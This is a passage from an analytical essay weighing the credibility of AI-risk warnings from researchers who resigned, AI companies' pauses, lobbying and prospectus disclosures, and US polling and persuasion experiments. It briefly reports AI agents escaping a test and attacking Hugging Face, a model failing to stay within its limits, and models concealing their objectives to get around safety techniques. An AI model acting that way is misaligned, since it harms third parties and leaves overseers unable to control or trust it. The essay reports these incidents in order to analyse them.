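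Employees can recognise the problem themselves. When Palisade's interviewers brought up marketing with Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, she invited people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The remark was candid, but people still can't know from it which way to correct for her salary.

People who leave an AI company no longer have to please it, but they acquire interests of their own. *Big Technology* points out that speaking out against AI companies can make a good career, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaigning organisations. Someone who resigned because they thought AI was dangerous may also find it embarrassing to change their mind. Former employees who dismiss the danger have interests too, especially if they have moved to other AI companies or still own shares in the old one. To judge what any of them gave up to speak, a listener would have to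 know what the job was worth, what replaced it and how much of this the speaker could foresee.

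## What resignations, pauses and forgone money show

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes his explanation: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Anyone who thinks that people at AI companies talk of disaster to raise the share price has to explain why Coxon did so after giving up the shares.

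A reader can judge a resignation or a refusal of money by asking what the person gave up and whether someone insincere would have given it up too. She can then ask whether the act is evidence against reporting bias or knowledge bias, and what else could explain it. AI companies have also paused work, postponed plans and promised to slow down, and the same questions apply to them.

### Three resignations

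Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up the least. He left Google in May 2023, when he was 75 and, by his own account, getting too old for detailed technical work. Ten years earlier, Google had paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students. Someone in his position could easily have afforded to retire even with no fear of AI. Hinton also said Google had acted responsibly, so he wasn't accusing his employer of anything.

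His departure did remove one reason to suspect a reporting bias, since he no longer had to consider how his warnings affected Google. But his change of mind was the best evidence he offered. He used to think that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but by 2023 he no longer thought so. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. A man who has spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, has good reason to think well of them. His fear therefore counts against a knowledge bias, much as the lawyer's ties to industry did when he wanted to protect the river.

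Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million and that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists revealed the terms in May, and he kept the shares.

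A listener judging his sincerity should look at what he expected to lose when he refused, even though he lost nothing in the end. Someone with no serious objection to OpenAI would have signed. He could even have taken the money and kept warning about AI in general, because the promise covered only criticism of the company. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and wanted to be able to say so.

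Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI may be weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than Hinton's resignation, even though Hinton's cost much less. Kokotajlo had been writing about the risks for years before he joined OpenAI, so he might have feared AI whatever he found there, whereas Hinton was not looking for danger.

It is harder to estimate how much money Coxon gave up. He stated no figure for his shares, and he spent only four months at Anthropic, where employees have to stay for six months before they own any. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* wrongly describes a three-year stint at Anthropic, which would mean that he already owned some. Those three years were divided between OpenAI and Anthropic.

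Anyone who resigns gives up the shares he would have earned later, so what matters is how much Coxon lost by leaving in September instead of November. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic had promised him $2 million in shares over four years, with the first eighth due after six months. Waiting two months would have brought him $250,000 in shares.

He also had reason to think that he could soon sell shares, so if he had cared mainly about money, he would have waited. Anthropic (2026) had announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must file before offering shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

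Coxon accused both OpenAI and its competitor of acting irresponsibly and wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which such a ban would presumably hurt too. The shares are therefore another reason to believe him, although a suspicious listener might see them as a motive to damage OpenAI's competitor.

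His sacrifice supports some of his claims better than others. He was in a good position to know whether his colleagues express fear in private, so a listener mainly has to decide whether he reported it truthfully. His other claim, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is a forecast, and his sacrifice doesn't show that he is good at forecasting.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. Someone trying to do the company as much harm as possible would have left that out.

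### Fame, books and jobs

Critics reply that speaking out can advance a career. One day after he resigned, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. If he valued that attention more than the shares, he gained by leaving, and someone with no fear of AI might have done the same. Giving up the shares added to the attention, since Axios presented the loss as a scoop.

This explanation requires him to have foreseen the reward. Most resignation posts on social media do not reach 115 million views, and a 27-year-old researcher with little public reputation could hardly have counted on it. Hinton was already famous. Kokotajlo did become well known, mostly through *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and several colleagues published a year after he left OpenAI. But in April 2024 he would have had to bet most of his family's wealth on the success of a scenario he had not yet written.

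Listeners also tend to notice the people who gained from taking the risk. Suppose 50 researchers resign over safety, and 5 of them get book deals. Anyone who reads about only those 5 will think resigning is a reliable way to get one, when the chance was 1 in 10. Mills mentions other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, but few members of the public could name them.

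The objection applies more strongly to what these people say later, once they earn a living by warning about AI. As with Inglis and the climate, the first step is still good evidence of what they believed when they took it.

### What companies gave up

A company's beliefs are harder to infer than an employee's, because its executives may disagree and most of what it does serves several purposes. It can also afford gestures that would ruin an employee financially.

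| Act | What it cost | Could an insincere company have afforded it? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms (February 2026) | Federal business and a long court case | Not easily | Objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (August and September 2026) | Time, and a product to sell | Yes, for a while | Fear of another accident |
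| Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators (September 2026) | Some secrecy | Yes, if it expected them to find little | A wish to reassure customers and regulators |
| Amodei asked the industry to slow down (September 2026) | Nothing unless rivals agreed | Yes | A wish to hold rivals back |

Anthropic made the clearest sacrifice in a dispute that had little to do with extinction. It refused to give the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.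 Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could drive other customers away.

Anthropic may not have foreseen how far the government would go, but it went to court instead of giving in. This is good evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. It is also evidence against the view that Anthropic will say anything to win business. But a company can object to spying on citizens without thinking that AI will kill them, so the refusal adds little support to Amodei's warning.

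OpenAI's pauses have more to do with losing control of AI. In August 2026 it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause on work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

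OpenAI took these steps alone and lost ground as a result. By late October, Anthropic clearly had the best model available, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, who expected Anthropic to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. That expected release also suggests the loss was limited, since shelving one model matters less when another is on the way.

A company might pause because of risks much less serious than extinction. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and angry regulators. A model that ignores its limits is also a bad product. An airline that grounds a faulty plane shows that it fears a crash, but it may still think flying is safe.

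Even so, the pauses are some evidence about the facts as well as OpenAI's sincerity, because it paused in response to something its models had done. A listener can reasonably conclude that OpenAI has trouble confining its models, but she needs further arguments to conclude that AI could cause human extinction.

### Acting alone and offering to act together

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. If this gave researchers even an extra year or two, and they used it to make AI safer, he wrote, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Moran (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, an article about the company's share sale.

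Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Anthropic committed to one measure without waiting for anyone else, promising independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice for a company compared with a pause, but it makes lying riskier, because people the company doesn't control could contradict what it says about its models. How much riskier depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to look at and publish what they find.

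In October, Anthropic published a prospectus, and thezvi concludes from it that the company will admit evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

An offer to slow down only if rivals do too has a lower expected cost than the slowdown itself. Suppose a slowdown would cost a company 10 billion dollars, and it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rivals will agree to one. The offer's expected cost is then 500 million dollars. The cost may be lower than that, because a company that slows down along with its rivals keeps its place among them. It might even gain if a rival had just moved ahead, and thezvi thinks Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI at the time of the essay.

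Someone who sincerely fears AI could have good reason to attach the same condition. If Anthropic stopped alone and less careful companies carried on, it would lose its influence and the world might be no safer. But an insincere chief executive could have made the same offer, so we can't tell from it whether Amodei is sincere. Signing an open letter, such as the statement on extinction or "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, requires even less sacrifice.

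The offer would become informative if rivals accepted it, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would then have to slow down or find an excuse.

### Acts that point the other way

In the same month that it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

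This makes later promises less convincing. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". His statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, included no condition about rivals. But Anthropic had set its share price the evening before, so the pledge could not reduce the amount it raised, and the company will give something up only if it one day has to act on the pledge.

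Anthropic is at least better placed to keep the pledge than most listed companies. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the vote, so outside shareholders could not outvote them to get faster growth or to hold them to the pledge. A trust elects four of the seven directors and might try to make the founders keep it, though thezvi regards the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

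Meanwhile Anthropic has made slowing down more expensive. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about 895.4 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It owes 69.8 billion of this within 12 months, and it must pay some of its largest suppliers whether or not it uses what it has ordered. One set of agreements, with Musk's company SpaceXAI, comes to as much as 120.5 billion dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic signed or amended these agreements between May and October 2026, in the months before and after Amodei's essay.

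Anthropic needs much of this computing power to serve its existing customers, so a pause in training would not waste all of it. Still, a company that expected to slow down soon would have reason to keep its commitments small. If Anthropic slows down despite its large commitments, that will be far more convincing than any essay.

thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in his reply to Coxon that he was worried about superintelligence arising from this same process.

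Coxon attributed this to the familiar belief that a careful company must get there first. If he is right, continued growth doesn't prove the warnings false. But this reasoning leads Anthropic to build much the same things as a company with no fear would, so a listener can't tell from what it builds whether it is afraid.

### Arguing for weaker laws

Lobbying is a better test, because a company that says it can't stop alone should welcome a law that makes its rivals stop too.

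OpenAI's lobbying in Europe does not fit its warnings very well. In June 2023, weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction, TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk. OpenAI could fairly reply that the systems of the time were not the ones it feared.

Anthropic took a middle position on California's Senate Bill 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop provisions that would have let the state enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and to rely more on holding companies liable afterwards. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

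Liability can deter a company from causing a chemical spill, but it works less well against extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic's reason for the change it sought was that the field was too young for officials to know which precautions worked, and someone who feared AI could agree. But fear of a catastrophe that happens only once does not easily explain why Anthropic sought this change rather than another.

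In 2025 Anthropic supported a later California bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the bill required little new of it. A stronger test would be whether the company supported a bill that required it to delay a model it was ready to sell.

### Putting off a share sale

On 11 September 2026 Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would not sell shares to the public that year because the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". This looks like a large sacrifice, since OpenAI might have been worth a trillion dollars on the stock market.

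The company's earlier statements make it look much smaller. In June, OpenAI had said that a listing might be "a while" off, because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had risen and then fallen sharply after their debut. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She added that the $122 billion the company had raised in March gave it flexibility.

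OpenAI would therefore probably have waited even if Altman had no concerns about safety, so a listener can learn almost nothing about his concerns from the delay. Friar had left open the possibility of an earlier listing if business went very well, and Altman gave up at most that possibility.

The delay may have cost more than Altman expected. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that by the end of October OpenAI was seeking about 20 billion dollars from private investors instead of 30 billion, and at a lower valuation. But as with Kokotajlo's shares, only the cost Altman could foresee should count.

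Anthropic did not delay its own share sale for safety reasons. The Business Times' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* describes doubts in early November about whether the sale could go ahead, but these concerned the company's valuation, falling technology shares and political opposition to data centres. Two weeks later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record.

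AI Central reports that each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give 80 per cent of his or her shares in the company to charity. If they honour the pledge, they will keep only 20 cents of every dollar that a frightening speech adds to the value of their shares. That makes simple greed a less likely reason for Amodei's warnings, although the remaining fifth would still be a fortune. The pledge doesn't rule out ambition, since the founders still control the company and may enjoy giving away billions.

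### Warning investors of extinction

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, because American securities law lets people who buy shares sue if a prospectus misstates or leaves out something important.

Legal liability should make people trust a prospectus more than a speech, but mostly about facts the company can check. Investors are much more likely to sue over a danger the company failed to mention than over one it warned of that never happened. Lawyers therefore advise companies to mention every danger, even very unlikely ones.

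By October Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of its warning. Hubinger had publicly put the risk above 10 per cent, and Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Any shareholder who later sued could have quoted them both. Wanting to avoid such a lawsuit is enough to explain the warning, whatever Anthropic's executives think.

The length of the warnings proves little. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but it also quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, who says that companies commonly list a great many. SpaceX's risks took up only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. However, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary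 risks*, counts 69,800 words for Anthropic, 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote almost three-quarters as much as Anthropic without mentioning the end of humanity.

Some of what Anthropic admitted about its existing models is more informative. It told investors that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline as a result. Anthropic can check the first claim and could be liable if it were false. A company might hint that its models can deceive people in order to make them sound impressive, but it would be less keen to add that it may become unable to detect the deception.

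The tone of Anthropic's prospectus also doesn't fit well with the idea that warnings about AI are a sales pitch. thezvi complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly routine and tries to sound like a normal company. If executives thought that talk of extinction impressed investors, they would have had good reason to include more of it, though they may have held back partly because lawyers dislike exaggeration. In their letter to shareholders, the founders did present the danger as a reason for the company to exist, but they put it mildly, writing of helping the world to enjoy AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

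The warning does not seem to have cost Anthropic much. The company had expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, but it sold them for $83, and they opened at $111.50. They might have sold for even more without the warning, but there is good reason to doubt it. A warning that sales could fall by a tenth would make investors prefer another company's shares. But as thezvi points out, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, and so will every other investment. An investor would have reason to pay less only if she thought the warning would lead to strict laws or drive away customers before then.

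## What the public believes and whom it trusts

How the public interprets warnings of extinction partly determines whether they lead to strict laws or drive away customers. Pollsters asked Americans about AI several times in September 2026, in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. Most said they were worried about the danger, and most said they didn't trust the people who run AI companies.

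### How many people are afraid

The number of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity depends on how pollsters ask. A poll by the research firm Public First for Politico asked about the size of the risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned people were. An earlier poll for the magazine The Argument asked whether extinction was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

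| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

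One person could agree with the first two statements and reject the third. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can call it unlikely, consider it a moderate risk and be very concerned about it. The gap between 27 per cent in June and 63 per cent in September therefore doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer.

The strongest answers in the two September polls are closer together. In Public First's poll, 37 per cent thought either that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity (17 per cent) or that the risk was significant (20 per cent). In Quinnipiac's, 38 per cent were very concerned.

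Even people who strongly fear AI don't seem preoccupied with it. Only 6 per cent of voters polled by The Argument named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all those polled thought that extinction was likely but left AI off their list. Some may think they can do nothing about it, and others may never have considered the question until a pollster asked.

People also fear more than one kind of danger from AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone who mainly fears criminals using AI may tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without sharing Hubinger's fear of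 a superintelligence that nobody can control.

Supporters of both parties share this fear, though not equally. In Public First's poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 17 per cent of each group thought destruction almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap on how serious the risks of AI are. In its survey of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

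Public First also polled Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Believing a warning from someone you distrust

Most of Quinnipiac's respondents distrusted the AI company leaders giving the warnings. Forty-five per cent did not trust them at all, another 29 per cent did not trust them much, and only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. Many of those who distrust the leaders must share their fear, because if 73 per cent of people are concerned and 74 per cent are distrustful, at least 47 per cent must be both.

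People can distrust someone and still believe some of what he says, so this need not be puzzling. Suppose a man tells his neighbours that his dog bites. They believe him and keep their children away, but they also think less of him for keeping the dog. If he adds that he has it under control, they may distrust that claim, partly because they believed his warning.

When Public First asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity, about half of respondents thought the leaders genuinely believe it. Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Ng's view of the warnings is therefore a minority view in the United States, even though most people there distrust the executives who give them.

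If the two polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders in general but think they are sincere about this danger. (Half plus 74 per cent comes to 124 per cent, so the two groups must overlap by 24.)

The question about motives combines two groups that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory separates. Someone who thinks Amodei is right and someone who thinks he is sincere but deluded would both say that he believes his warning. The 26 per cent who chose marketing suspect a reporting bias, but the answers don't show how many people suspect a knowledge bias. The question also forces people who think Amodei both believes the warning and finds it useful to choose one answer.

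It would also help to know how the people who chose marketing answered the question about risk. Nearly all of them could belong to the 37 per cent who didn't say the risk was at least moderate. But some may think both that the executives are exaggerating for profit and that AI is dangerous, perhaps because they have heard so from somebody else.

Americans can attribute mixed motives to AI companies. In May 2026 YouGov asked 2,064 adults why the companies encourage people to use AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make tasks easier. Because a majority named each motive, some people must have named both a selfish one and a generous one. This is a little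 more subtle than we would expect from the principle of minimal causation, though people may find it easier to keep several motives in mind when a pollster lists them.

### Did the warnings cause the fear?

If people fear AI because executives surprised them with warnings, their fear should have risen when the warnings came. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

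The public's general opinion of AI hardly changed. Thirty-nine per cent thought it was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 per cent in August, a difference that chance could easily produce if the August sample was about as large. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March. Neither question was about extinction, so people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing these answers.

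Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, treated the warnings as evidence when she supported the calls for a pause in her annual speech in September. According to Digi24, she reasoned that if the people developing the technology are clear about the matter, Europe should be clear too. Her argument depends on who gave the warning, as the surprise explanation requires, but we can't infer how the public reasons from one politician's speech.

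Longer-term trends suggest that much of the public's fear predates the warnings of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% |
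| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 56% | 49% |

The total rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then barely changed. Executives' warnings could have contributed to the rise, since Altman and others signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and using a chatbot for the first time could have made people uneasy even without those warnings.

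Other polls taken before September 2026 found fear specifically about humanity's future. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement that the executives had signed two months earlier. A survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The warnings of September 2026 can't have caused this earlier fear, although previous warnings may have contributed to it.

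Overall concern has been stable, but liberals and conservatives have moved sharply in opposite directions. Pew found that between 2023 and June 2026 concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar split on extinction. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent.

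Surprise could explain this difference if liberals are more likely than conservatives to expect big companies to hide the harm they do, since an executive who admitted that his product was dangerous would then surprise liberals more. But party loyalty is a simpler explanation. President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, so conservatives have heard from someone they trust that they can stay calm, while liberals may have grown more suspicious of a technology he promotes.

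### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the opinion research company Engagious tested executives' warnings on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women to find a message that would win support for regulating AI. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show their reaction as they listen.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests. The first, in late July, tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

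In the second round in August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

These results suggest that an incident can persuade people who are unmoved by an executive's opinion. A conservative who thinks Altman is trying to promote his company can explain his warning without supposing that AI is dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain that way, because the victim reported it before OpenAI did.

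However, Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which listeners had found unconvincing, with the claim that AI dehumanises them. Either change could have made the rest of the script more persuasive. The focus groups also heard a vivid story in one round and three men's opinions in the other, so a vivid story about something else might have worked as well.

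Participants in the first round supported the six regulations Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants companies to report accidents may be thinking of her children or her electricity bill, so her support for regulation is poor evidence that she has accepted a warning about extinction.

### Believing the danger but doubting the remedy

The most consistent finding across the polls is that people doubt AI companies' promises. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Most respondents to CBS News' September poll doubted that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

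Like the neighbours of the man with the dog, these people can accept an executive's warning that his technology is dangerous and reject his assurance that he is the right person to handle the danger. According to the theory, they might do so because the warning may go against his company's interest, while the assurance supports the case for letting the company stay in business. Listeners who suspect a reporting bias therefore have reason to discount the assurance.

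But people can hold this view without believing the executives' warnings. Someone who learned to fear AI from films or from the news about Hugging Face would also doubt that the companies can control it. Her fear and distrust would come from different sources, and neither would need to affect the other.

Distrust of AI companies also doesn't prove that their warnings backfired, because Americans distrust other institutions too. In a YouGov survey for CBS News in May, two-thirds of respondents thought that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which people had little confidence in either party to manage AI. If people think badly of nearly everyone who might control AI, their distrust of executives may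 have little to do with what the executives said.

### Experiments that change the message or the speaker

Polls can't show which explanation is right, because people who trust executives differ in many other ways from people who don't. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people the same warning from different speakers. Most experiments on AI risk have varied the warning instead.

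*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who saw headlines about AI catastrophes, present problems such as discrimination, or AI's benefits. Participants were much more worried about the present problems than about future catastrophes. These experiments help to explain why few voters call AI a top issue, but they don't show whether an executive is a better or worse person to warn them.

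Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer. It randomly assigned participants to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an article from *Wired* that didn't mention existential risk. The writers differ in their reputations and interests, but they also made different arguments. If readers found Russell more convincing than Aschenbrenner, we couldn't tell whether that was because of who he is or what he argued.

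One experiment did vary the source. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an online study of 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Each participant looked for 40 seconds at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a "visible" or "invisible" risk from AI. The post was attributed to an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Zhang randomly assigned each participant to one of the 12 combinations of risk and source. She measured their trust in AI and in science before and after the post, and also asked how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI.

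Zhang published the raw data in June, but not the results. The experiment could test the theory only in part, even with results. A participant might trust scientists more than AI companies because scientists know more, because they seem more honest, or because she didn't expect a company to criticise its own product. Zhang didn't tell participants what a company would gain or lose, and no company in the experiment reassured them.

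The groups may also have been too small. About 106 people saw a post from each kind of source. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The effects of surprise in earlier experiments were often smaller than that.

No published experiment seems to have varied what people believe an AI company has to gain from warning them, so the main argument about executives' motives lacks the most relevant kind of evidence.

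### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

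The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
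|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it.)

Anyone who attends a talk with that title knows what the speaker will argue. Soares confirmed his audience's expectancy about as completely as a speaker can, and many people still moved towards his position. This was most likely because they found his arguments convincing, especially if they hadn't heard them before, so surprise isn't needed to explain the shift.

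But everyone heard Soares, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker. His confidence or his knowledge may have impressed the newcomers. They may also have trusted him because he runs a nonprofit and has no AI company to promote, though he did have a book to sell. An executive giving the same talk might have persuaded more people or fewer.

The talk may not have caused the whole change. Kestin and Soares had no control group that heard a different talk, and they acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more fear after hearing about extinction for an hour. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been the least willing to answer the second. The survey also recorded answers in broad ranges, so a move from 59 to 61 per cent would count as a 20-point change, while a move from 41 to 59 would count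 as no change.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The event is reasonable evidence that hearing the case for the danger can make interested people more worried, but it can't show whom the wider public would believe.

### An experiment that could isolate the speaker

A better experiment would use an invented AI company, so that nobody already had an opinion of its chief executive. Participants would read that a government is considering strict safety tests for new AI systems. They would then read a statement from the executive, either warning that AI could escape human control or reassuring the public that it won't.

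Before reading the statement, some participants would learn that the company already meets the proposed standard and its competitors don't, so public alarm would help it. Others would learn that the tests would keep its main product off the market for a year, so alarm would hurt it. A third group would read the same statement from a university engineer who has tested the company's systems and has no money in AI. This experiment would change both the speaker's position and his background, whereas Eagly, Wood and Chaiken changed only the background.

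| What listeners learn about the speaker | Position they should expect | Predicted effect of a warning | Predicted effect of reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gains from alarm | Warning | Weaker | Stronger |
| The company loses from alarm | Reassurance | Stronger | Weaker |
| The speaker has no stake | Neither | In between | In between |

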